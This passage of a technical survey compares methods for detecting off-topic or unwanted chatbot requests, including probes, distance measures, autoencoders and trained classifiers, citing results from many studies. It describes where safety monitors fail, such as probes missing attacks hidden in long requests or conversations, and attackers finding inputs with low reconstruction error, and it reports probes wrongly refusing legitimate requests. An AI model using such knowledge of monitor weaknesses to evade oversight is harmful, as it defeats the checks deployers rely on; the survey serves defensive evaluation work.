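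A probe's accuracy can also greatly overstate how well it works. In a space with more dimensions than there are examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fitted probes to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, using hidden states with up to thousands of dimensions. The paper warns that accuracy on those 48 prompts shows only that they are separable, and it reports comparison probes trained on pairs of innocuous topics such as food and technology. Only results on texts left out of the training set are evidence that a probe works.

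### Distances and a probe on the same requests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B. Every detector judged users' requests, before the model had generated an answer. The probe used the hidden state of the last token, at whichever layer best separated a set of development examples. The table gives the FPR@95 of each detector:

| In-domain text | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | Linear probe |
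|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 3% | 0.5% | 94% | 0% |
| Discussion posts (20 Newsgroups) | 70% | 0.2% | 67% | 0% |
| Travel requests (CLINC150) | 97% | 75% | 41% | 0% |
| Banking requests (CLINC150) | 96% | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| Some kinds of banking request (Banking77) | 99.7% | 83% | 97% | 18% |

Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly on the first two collections, where the out-of-domain text was far from the in-domain text. It failed on Banking77, where catching 95% of the out-of-domain requests meant rejecting nearly all the in-domain ones. Banking77 is the hardest collection because all its requests come from bank customers, and the detector had to accept some of its 77 kinds of request and reject others. The probe made no false alarms in four of the five tests.

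A simpler detector shows how much training the weights matters. It measures how far a request lies along the line from the average permitted example to the average unwanted one. Although it also uses examples from both groups and the best layer, its FPR@95 on Banking77 was 81%, hardly better than Mahalanobis distance.

Some of the probe's advantage probably comes from its choice of layer, since the distance methods used the model's last layer. In a separate test, Li, Wang and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance at the layer they had selected for the probe. With travel requests as the domain and banking requests as the outside text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.99, about the same as the probe's 0.98. In the main comparison, its AUROC on travel requests was only 0.86. Li, Wang and colleagues don't say which outside requests they used in the main comparison, so the two figures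 may not be strictly comparable. Still, a deployer who has enough unwanted examples to choose a layer might also get good results with a distance method.

### Why the same kind of probe scored 0.96 and 0.45

The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on Banking77 in the paper's main comparison, but in another test a probe of the same design had an AUROC of 0.45 on Banking77, slightly worse than chance.

The low score probably arose because the probe was tested on kinds of request it had not seen in training. In that test, Li, Wang and colleagues treated 38 kinds of request as permitted and 39 as outside. They trained the probe on one portion of the outside requests and tested it on what the paper's appendix calls "held-out intents", which suggests that the two portions contained different kinds. In the main comparison, the outside requests in training and testing probably covered the same kinds. If so,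 the probe could recognise more examples of the kinds it had learned, scoring 0.96, but its training did not help with new kinds, where it scored 0.45.

This explanation is still an inference. The 38 permitted and 39 outside kinds make up all 77, so any kinds used only for training must have come from the 39, and the paper does not explain how it divided them. But the explanation fits how probes work. For example, a boundary that separates questions about lost cards from questions about exchange rates won't necessarily put questions about mortgages on the correct side.

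Distance methods, which compute their scores without out-of-domain examples, did better than the probe in the fine-grained test. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70 and nearest neighbours 0.60. But at a threshold meant to flag about 5% of permitted requests, Mahalanobis distance caught only 18% of out-of-domain requests. The probe caught 4%, no more than flagging requests at random would.

### False refusals when a probe enforces a scope

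Two studies used probes to keep a chatbot to its purpose and measured, directly or indirectly, how many legitimate requests were rejected as a result. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) worked with Mistral 7B and defined its purpose by task, such as summarising or solving maths problems. Their probe, more elaborate than a linear one, combined the average hidden states from every layer and passed them through a small neural network. They trained it on about 2,000 permitted and 2,000 unwanted requests, then tested it on a type of request absent from both sets, such as general knowledge questions.

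| Permitted tasks | Method | Permitted requests refused | Unfamiliar off-task requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and writing | Written instructions alone | 10% | 58% |
| | Fine-tuning the model to refuse | 1% | 72% |
| | Probe | 19% | 9% |
| Maths and programming | Written instructions alone | 16% | 72% |
| | Fine-tuning the model to refuse | 0% | 48% |
| | Probe | 4% | 7% |

The probe missed far fewer off-task requests than written instructions or fine-tuning did. For classification and writing, however, it refused on average almost a fifth of the requests it should have accepted, and this rate varied widely. Over-refusal recurred in several of Yunis and colleagues' other experiments. Their probe handled unfamiliar requests much better than the one in the Banking77 test, most likely because its permitted and unwanted tasks differed so much. A request to continue a story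 and a maths problem have far less in common than two questions about a bank card.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, working with the research programme Apart Lab, repeated part of this study on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. They used multiple-choice exam questions, allowing science and mathematics and using a linear probe to block everything else. They counted a blocked question as a wrong answer, so the fall in accuracy gives a rough idea of the false refusal rate, which they did not report.

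| Accuracy | 3B alone | 3B with probe | 1B alone | 1B with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics (permitted) | 50.7% | 43.5% | 38.2% | 20.1% |
| Humanities | 67.0% | 0.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% |
| Social sciences | 59.4% | 0.9% | 44.1% | 0.8% |
| Other subjects | 65.9% | 4.3% | 52.3% | 2.3% |

The probe refused about 14% of permitted questions on the larger model and 47% on the smaller one, assuming it was equally likely to block questions the model would have answered correctly and those it would have got wrong. Delcourt and colleagues describe the effect on permitted questions as minimal, especially for the 3B model, but refusing nearly half of legitimate questions would be a serious problem for a deployed service. Yunis and colleagues also found that probes did worse on smaller models. They suggest that a small model packs the relevant information into fewer numbers, which makes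 it harder for a simple probe to extract.

Asking the model directly did not work as well. When Delcourt and colleagues used the 3B model itself as the classifier, its accuracy on humanities questions fell only from 67.0% to 54.5%, so most of the forbidden questions must have got through. The model's hidden states contained information about the subject that it did not use well when asked to classify the questions in words.

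### Probes in commercial systems

Probes appeal to companies because they reuse hidden states the model already computes. In *SCOPE*'s measurements, the probe added 1.5% to the time the model took to process a request. Running a second language model as a monitor can double the cost of a service. But a company using a hosted model may have no access to its hidden states, as with token probabilities.

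Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are off-policy rather than out-of-domain, because Gemini is a general assistant that may discuss computer security. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind that deployment. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained the probes mostly on short requests, and tested them on kinds of traffic that a public service would receive.

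| | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Probe selected for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long requests about code | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
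| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens, and it missed 99% of the attacks in very long requests. Averaging dilutes the signal from the attack, as it does with perplexity, but here on a much larger scale. A probe that takes the highest moving average of the scores avoids this dilution, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, because harmless passages in a long text have many chances to score highly by accident.

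The probe Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and uses the highest average. It caught nearly all of the long attacks with few false alarms on long code requests, but missed a quarter of the attacks spread over a conversation. Training an ordinary probe on long requests worked about as well overall, but took 22 times as much compute.

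Combining the probe with a language model gave the lowest overall error. The probe classifies the clear cases, and those with middling scores, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars overlap. The measure of overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a deployer with other priorities might choose a different probe.

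The Gemini study tested only requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to the request and response together, which is closer to what a deployer needs for checking answers. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot traffic, the best probe was nearly as hard to attack as separate classifiers built from small Claude models. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes a probe and a classifier worth combining. If two detectors each miss 10% of unwanted texts and their errors are independent, 1% of those texts will get past both.

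### New data and new models

Performance on unfamiliar text also drops in tasks other than Banking77. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests and found accuracies above 98% on new examples from the same datasets. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to almost zero. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the training prompts. Accuracy near zero is worse than guessing and would mean that these patterns were associated with the opposite label in the new data.

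Some probes are less fragile. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes for a different task, detecting when a model mixes up which facts in a prompt belong together. The researchers fitted the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of competing information. After each change, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence on all six models tested. When they made two changes at once, it did so on five of the six. The probe may have held up because these changes were narrower than a move to a new dataset.

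A probe can also go wrong when the model changes but the text doesn't, though minor technical differences seem harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes, which worked equally well on prompts when the model ran at a different numerical precision or processed a different number of requests at once.

Replacing the model with a new version is riskier. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 such tests on 16 public model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

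AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test, so it did not reveal this problem. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of the texts and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the old threshold. A deployer who checks only AUROC after an update would conclude that the detector still works, even though it turns away fifteen times as many legitimate users.

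The deployer can repair the threshold without any new labels by running the harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where the damage was most common, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study in which a similar repair worked only if the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. A health service whose patients have started asking about a new vaccine would therefore need to add such questions to its stored prompts before resetting the threshold.

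## Can reconstruction error or unusual internal features reveal out-of-domain text?

A detector can use a compressor fitted only to permitted text and flag any text whose representation the compressor reproduces poorly. This worked fairly well on a small dialogue system in 2018, but a compressor can also reproduce some very unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly. Few researchers have tested the method on current language models. A newer approach breaks hidden states down into thousands of features and looks for unusual combinations. It was better than the likelihood ratio at telling news topics apart, but worse when the outside text also differed in style.

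### Compressing permitted text

An *autoencoder* is a neural network with two parts. The encoder φ turns a list of numbers r into a shorter list, and the decoder ψ rebuilds an approximation of the original from it. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the *reconstruction error*:

error(r) = ‖r − ψ(φ(r))‖²

The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. If the original is (3, 1, 2) and the decoder returns (3, 2, 4), the error is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The shorter list can't hold all the information in the original, so a low error depends on regularities in the training examples. If those examples are all permitted text, other text may lack the same regularities and have a higher error.

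Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, built such a detector for users' requests to a Korean dialogue system that covered eight domains, including car navigation, restaurants, music and weather. They trained it on 80% of their 5,755 in-domain sentences and tested it on the remaining 20% and 2,200 out-of-domain sentences about finance, stocks, jobs, study and small talk.

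They first trained a network to sort in-domain sentences into the eight domains, and used its last hidden layer to represent each sentence. The autoencoder then compressed this representation to half its length. At the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates were equal, both were 7.02%. The detector would reject about 80 of the roughly 1,150 in-domain test sentences and accept about 150 of the 2,200 out-of-domain ones.

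Much of this success came from the representation, as the equal error rates show:

| How the sentence is represented | Autoencoder | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to sort sentences into domains | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| Word counts, weighted towards distinctive words | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Plain word counts | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Average of word embeddings | 34.2% | 20.1% |

The autoencoder was the best detector only in the first row. Ryu and colleagues also report results only for the best training setting they tried, which may overstate performance.

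The error rate tended to rise as the researchers increased the number of permitted domains from two to seven, but it fell when they added an eighth. They conclude that an autoencoder can become less accurate as domains are added, probably because varied texts have fewer regularities in common. That would be a problem for a chatbot that covers all of health care.

### How an unfamiliar input can have no error

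Suppose each text has only two numbers, and the permitted texts lie on the line y = x between (−2, −2) and (2, 2). A compressor that keeps only the direction (1, 1) replaces each point with the nearest point on that line. It turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), for a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, but (10, 10) is on the line, so its error is 0. A nearest-neighbour detector would correctly rank (10, 10) as further out of domain, because it is more than 11 units from the nearest permitted text, while (1, −1) is only about 1.4 units away.

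*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder that has reached its best fit reconstructs some points with zero error at any distance from the data. The same is true of *principal component analysis*, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Both methods return a point unchanged if it lies entirely in the directions they keep, and those directions extend without limit.

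Non-linear autoencoders can fail in a similar way. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the training data, these units stop switching on or off, and the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of these digits. The autoencoder reconstructed it with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Networks with smoother units were less prone to this but could still reproduce points between two clusters of training data, where Mahalanobis distance can also fail.

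Whether the failures appeared depended on the random starting point of training, and sometimes changed from one pass through the data to the next. A deployer that has only permitted examples therefore can't easily tell whether its own autoencoder is affected. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for strange inputs with low reconstruction error. Their experiments used synthetic points and images, and their proof does not guarantee that any real sentence has a representation like (10, 10). But an attacker who can try many strings of symbols might find one that does.

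Training does not prevent these failures because, as *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) points out, the objective does not penalize an autoencoder for reconstructing outliers well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, still lists this as the main limitation of autoencoders.

Reconstruction error also depends on the size of a representation, which can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives the example of an all-black image, whose numbers are all zero. An autoencoder without constant terms returns all zeros for it, so the error is zero whatever data the autoencoder was trained on. Representations with small numbers tend to have small errors, and image classifiers tend to produce smaller numbers for unfamiliar inputs.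 If an autoencoder always loses a fifth of a representation's length, a representation of length 10 has a squared error of 4, and one of length 2 has a squared error of 0.16. Zhou therefore corrects the error for the size of the representation.

### The evidence from language models

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared ten detectors on embeddings that models such as Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models produced from existing texts. Two of the detectors, an autoencoder and principal component analysis, used reconstruction error. The deep-learning detectors, including the autoencoder, had no advantage over simpler ones such as nearest neighbours.

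How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the texts. In one test, the in-domain texts were a single category of encyclopedia entry and the out-of-domain texts came from four other categories. With the best embedding, the ten detectors had an average AUROC of 0.98. In another test, the in-domain texts were internet discussion posts on 19 subjects and the out-of-domain texts were "for sale" notices. The best average in that test was only 0.72. These averages don't isolate reconstruction error, but they fit Ryu and colleagues' finding that out-of-domain text is harder to detect when the domain is broad.

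Evidence on generated text is even scarcer. *State-Reification Networks* (2019) added an autoencoder to a small character-level language model and measured reconstruction error as the model continued from its own output. The error was 103% of its level on real text after 50 characters, 112% after 180, and 134% after 300. The error increased as the output drifted away from the training text, but this drift need not involve a change of subject. If larger models drift in the same way, a fixed threshold would flag long in-domain answers more often than short ones.

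### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a *sparse autoencoder* turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as company acquisitions. For a hidden state h, a list of features z and a rebuilt hidden state ĥ, training typically minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

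The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features so that only a few account for each hidden state, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on broad text to study how a model works, so a tax answer may have as low a reconstruction error as a health answer. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine this error with a measure of how unusual the active features are:

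F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

Here s is the median error after training, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature active in 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, while one active in half of them has a weight of 0, so rare features raise the score most.

One test of the combined score used a small version of GPT-2 trained only on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When typing errors were added to 80% of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean stories flagged 2.3% of those stories and missed 0.2% of the altered ones. The AUROC was 0.999, but it fell to 0.815 when only 20% of the words had errors. Mahalanobis distance did worse in both cases, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.762. These results don't show how well reconstruction error works alone.

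A detector that is good at finding typing errors may be bad at enforcing a domain. These are the average scores for four kinds of text:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| The same stories with typing errors in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The misspelled stories looked more unusual than poetry, although only their spelling had changed. A health chatbot with such a detector might turn away a patient who types badly and accept a neatly written question about tax. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more, probably because its training data contained many typos.

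Other methods use the features and ignore the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compare an image's features with the average features of the class that a classifier assigns to it. For one of their two classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 26% of out-of-domain images on average, compared with 34% for the best existing method they tested. On the hardest set of out-of-domain images, it accepted 84%. A chatbot has no such classes, so a detector for text needs to compare the features with something else.

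### Unusual steps from one layer to the next

Shaheen and Mendelson compare how features change as a text passes through the model. They use only permitted examples and do not fine-tune the model, but they do need access to its hidden states and a sparse autoencoder for each layer. Their method has five steps:

1. Run a text through the model and convert the hidden states at each layer into about 16,000 features.
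2. Average each feature over the text's tokens, and remove features that are common in text of all kinds.
3. Keep the ten strongest features at each layer, recording only which ones they are.
4. Across the permitted texts, count how often each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next.
5. Give a new text a high score if its pairs of features are rare in permitted text.

Let C(i, j) be the number of permitted texts with feature i at one layer and feature j at the next, and let N(i) be the sum of these counts over every j. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

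p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where D is the number of features and α is a constant that keeps the probability above zero for pairs that never occurred. With ten features at each layer, there are 100 pairs between one layer and the next. The score for that step is the average over these pairs:

a = −(1/100) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(j | i)

The text's overall score is the average of a over all the steps.

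For example, if α = 1, D = 16,000 and feature i is active in 400 permitted texts, each with ten features at the next layer, then N(i) is 4,000. If feature j is one of the ten in 300 of those texts, p(j | i) is 301/20,000 and the pair contributes 4.2 to the sum. If j never occurred with i, the probability would be 1/20,000 and the pair would contribute 9.9.

Looking at pairs of features seems to help. In a simpler version of the method, which only checked what had occurred in permitted text, the average AUROC was 0.84 for single features and 0.92 for pairs. Sequences of three features did no better than pairs.

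### Comparison with the likelihood ratio

Shaheen and Mendelson compared their method with the likelihood ratio, which uses the probabilities from a base model and a fine-tuned one. They ran both on the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The detectors judged existing texts and users' requests, not chatbot responses. The table gives the FPR@95:

| Test | Transitions, 2B | Ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 9B |
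|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Far: discussion posts against** | | | | |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 19.8% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 3.3% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 62.4% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| **Near: permitted against outside kinds** | | | | |
| News topics (AG News, four splits) | 3–51% | 67–80% | 31–59% | 70–79% |
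| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 17.6% | 16.9% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Voice commands (SNIPS) | 15.3% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 8.7% |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | 83.3% | 56.1% | 48.3% | 64.4% |

On the far tests, the ratio made almost no errors, while the transitions would reject 3% to 62% of permitted posts. A deployer that can fine-tune a model has no reason to choose transitions for this task.

On AG News, where each split permits one news topic and treats the other three as outside, the transitions did better than the ratio in every split. Fine-tuning on business news probably makes a model better at predicting news reports in general, so the ratio would fall for the other topics too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio did well on SNIPS, where the texts are also all of one kind, short voice commands. The transitions were still far from reliable. They wrongly rejected between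 31% and 59% of permitted stories in every split but one, where they rejected 3%. However, some of the outside stories they had to detect could also fit the permitted topic.

The method failed worst on CLINC150, where catching 95% of the outside requests with the smaller model meant rejecting 83% of the permitted ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse for the task. CLINC150 has 150 narrow kinds of request, and many of them activate the same features, so their transitions look alike. The larger model did better, which they take as a sign that greater capacity partly solves the problem.

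But the larger model did worse than the smaller one on ROSTD, on SNIPS and in three of the four AG News splits, so more capacity doesn't consistently help. The breadth of the domain may matter as much. The detector only has to separate the 150 permitted kinds of request, as a group, from everything else. Each permitted kind adds more familiar pairs of features, which leaves fewer pairs to mark a request as out-of-domain.

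The larger model's lead over the ratio on CLINC150 isn't strong evidence for transitions either, because Zhang and colleagues got 38.4% for the ratio with Llama 2, which is lower than any figure in that row.

It is also unclear how much the sparse autoencoders contribute. When Shaheen and Mendelson replaced the features with the 32 strongest numbers in each raw hidden state, the average AUROC on AG News fell from 0.91 to 0.75. But that test used only the positions of those numbers, not their values, which Mahalanobis distance and probes rely on. The paper did not compare its method with either of those detectors.

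The features come with descriptions, so staff can see which transitions affected a score, but the descriptions are not always helpful. For a news story about Microsoft's messaging software, two of the transitions that contributed most to the score led to a feature labelled "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity".

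## How well do trained classifiers recognise off-topic text?

A deployer can also train a classifier to compare each text with a written description of the system's purpose. These classifiers make few errors when the same language model generated their training and test data. Error rates were much higher in the only test on real requests, where a classifier for a bank's chatbot missed about half of the off-topic requests and wrongly flagged about one in six of the on-topic ones.

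### Judging relevance to the system prompt

Most of the detectors so far learn a single domain from samples of permitted text, so each new chatbot needs its own detector. Chua and colleagues, working with Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), built a classifier that should work for any chatbot with a defined purpose. It takes the system prompt and the user's request and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. A request for Python code is off-topic for a health chatbot but on-topic for a programming tutor, so the classifier has to learn how the request relates to the system prompt and can't rely on a list of forbidden subjects.

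They tried two designs. A *bi-encoder* converts the system prompt and the request into separate embeddings, which a small network then compares. A *cross-encoder* processes the two texts as a single input, so each word of the request can affect how the model represents the system prompt. Suppose a hospital chatbot's long system prompt has one line that allows questions about parking. A cross-encoder can match a question about parking to that line, but a bi-encoder has to compress the whole system prompt before comparing it with the request, and the line may have little effect on the resulting embedding.

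A bi-encoder saves computation by embedding the system prompt once and reusing the result, while a cross-encoder must process the prompt again with every request. GovTech measured only a small difference in speed on a modest GPU, where the bi-encoder took 27 milliseconds per request and the cross-encoder took 31.

### The GovTech results

A chatbot has no real users before its launch, so the GovTech team used GPT-4o to generate over two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half on-topic and half off-topic. To make the pairs varied, they changed the domain, length, language and style, and added random words to the instructions. They then compared their two classifiers with seven other methods on 17,201 pairs that they had kept out of training:

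| Method | Recall | Precision | FPR (approximate) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 95% | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 42% | 97% | 1% | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours among six examples | 63% | 94% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Cross-encoder before this training | 93% | 53% | 82% | 0.73 |
| ColBERT, a search model | 73% | 72% | 28% | 0.78 |
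| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse | 97% | 94% | 6% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, instructed to refuse | 91% | 85% | 16% | – |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 99% | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

The false positive rates follow from recall and precision if half of the test pairs were off-topic, as in the full dataset. (At least one figure for GPT-4o mini with instructions must be wrong, since its recall and precision don't give the F1 of 0.91 that the team reports.)

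The badly placed threshold for cosine similarity partly explains the gap between 99% and 42% recall. Similarity is also a poor substitute for relevance. The question "Where do I leave my car?" is on-topic for the instruction "Help visitors to the hospital", but the two texts have little in common.

Training mattered much more than the cross-encoder design. Before it was trained on the synthetic pairs, the same cross-encoder flagged about 82% of the on-topic requests as off-topic.

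Some systems still use cosine similarity. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that compares each request with the passages it retrieves from railway documents and rejects the request if the average similarity is below 0.3. It then compares its own response with the passages and rejects responses that score below 0.5. Comparing texts with documents on the same subject probably works better than comparing them with a list of instructions.

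The GovTech classifiers, by contrast, classify only the request. GovTech has used the same data-generation method to build detectors for unwanted responses, such as those that reveal the system prompt, but its published error rates are only for requests.

### Requests from other sources

GPT-4o generated both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing. When Chua and colleagues tested them on pairs generated by Llama 3.1 405B, recall fell to 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the bi-encoder.

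Performance fell further on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmless requests and attempts to obtain harmful answers. The researchers paired these with random system prompts from their own data, reasoning that a harmful request is off-topic for almost any specialised chatbot. The cross-encoder had an AUROC of 0.80 and a recall of 68%, while the bi-encoder had an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 82%.

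These AUROCs are hard to interpret because the researchers apparently gave the harmless requests random system prompts too. A harmless request for a travel article would then count as acceptable even if the system prompt described a tax chatbot. A classifier that judged relevance perfectly would flag nearly everything, harmful or not, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

Three collections that consist mainly of harmful requests avoid this problem, though they can't be used to measure false alarms. The cross-encoder did better than the bi-encoder on synthetic data, but it caught only 74% to 83% of the requests in these collections, while the bi-encoder caught 86% to 99%.

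### A test on real requests to a bank

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained classifiers for two systems at JPMorgan Chase, including a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. Their definition of an off-topic detector covers both the request and the response, but they tested the detector only on requests.

They had 250 real on-topic requests and needed off-topic ones to go with them. They generated these with three language models working in a loop:

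1. A generator reads some real requests and a written definition of the topic, and produces off-topic requests.
2. A discriminator receives one real and one synthetic request, guesses which is synthetic and explains why.
3. An optimiser uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch looks more like real requests.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on the 250 real and 250 synthetic requests. The test set contained 200 real requests labelled by people, of which 46 were off-topic. They report accuracy and *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, from which one can work out roughly how many errors each detector made:

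| Detector | Off-topic requests caught (of 46) | On-topic requests flagged (of 154) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 22 | 24 | 76% | 0.66 |
| Nomic embedding model, trained | 9 | 17 | 73% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 2 | 12 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 77% | 0.44 |

The untrained model had the highest accuracy because it flagged nothing. The trained model was the best of the four, but its false negative rate of about 52% and false positive rate of about 16% are far above the 1% error rates in GovTech's synthetic test.

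Lakara and colleagues conclude that small specialised models outperform large prompted ones, but their test is weak evidence for this because GPT-5.2 did implausibly badly. It flagged 8% of the on-topic requests and only 4% of the off-topic ones, which is worse than flagging at random, while the much older GPT-4o mini had done well on GovTech's data. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.2's instructions, which another language model wrote, defined the topic differently from the way the people who labelled the requests did.

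Every on-topic example in the researchers' training set was real and every off-topic one was synthetic, so a classifier could do well in training by learning to recognise machine-written text. The loop is meant to remove such clues, which may be why it helped. The same model trained on off-topic requests from a single pass through the generator had a macro-F1 of only 0.45. GovTech's data don't have this particular flaw because GPT-4o generated both classes.

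### Detecting health advice in responses

The classifiers above look for text outside a subject. A health chatbot may need a narrower detector, such as one that finds advice to a patient in an otherwise on-topic response. *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, built at IBM. The paper defines health advice as any explicit recommendation of what a person should do, whether or not the recommendation is good.

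Existing collections of health advice come from sources such as medical papers and online forums, which are written differently from chatbot responses. To get text that resembles real responses, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B what question each passage in these collections might answer. They then asked the same model that question and kept its response.

The new responses might not contain advice even if the original passages did, so they needed new labels. An existing classifier sorted the responses into provisional classes, and an algorithm divided each class into 20 clusters of similar texts. A person labelled only the response at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster got the same label. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 87.5% to 100% of these labels were correct, depending on the source of the original passages.

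They trained a 400-million-parameter model in two stages, first on a mixture that included many irrelevant texts and then only on synthetic text derived from real advice. They tested it on 402 texts, of which 241 contained advice:

| Detector | Advice missed | Other text flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in two stages | 15% | 14% |
| Trained on the original collections only | 19% | 19% |
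| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7% | 36% |

The small detector was 3.7 percentage points more accurate overall than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o missed half as much advice. A deployer that cares mostly about missed advice might prefer GPT-4o or lower the small detector's threshold.

Cheng and colleagues also ran their detector on 5,000 texts from IBM's production systems. Only eight contained health advice, and most had nothing to do with health. The version trained in two stages flagged 2.9% of the texts without health advice, and the version trained only in the first stage flagged 0.7%. The one-stage version's accuracy of 99.24% implies 38 errors, of which only 35 can be false alarms, so it must have missed three of the eight texts with health advice. By the same arithmetic, the two-stage version missed none. The researchers call the one-stage version their best on real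 data, but the three misses are reason to doubt this, even though eight examples are too few to estimate a false negative rate.

The two-stage version's false positive rate was about five times higher on the 402 test texts than in production, probably because the test texts without advice are still close to advice, whereas most production texts are about something else entirely.

### Topic drift over a conversation

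A user can also lead a chatbot off-topic partway through a conversation. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) studied this in *CantTalkAboutThis* by inserting off-topic messages, called *distractors*, into conversations that otherwise follow the system prompt.

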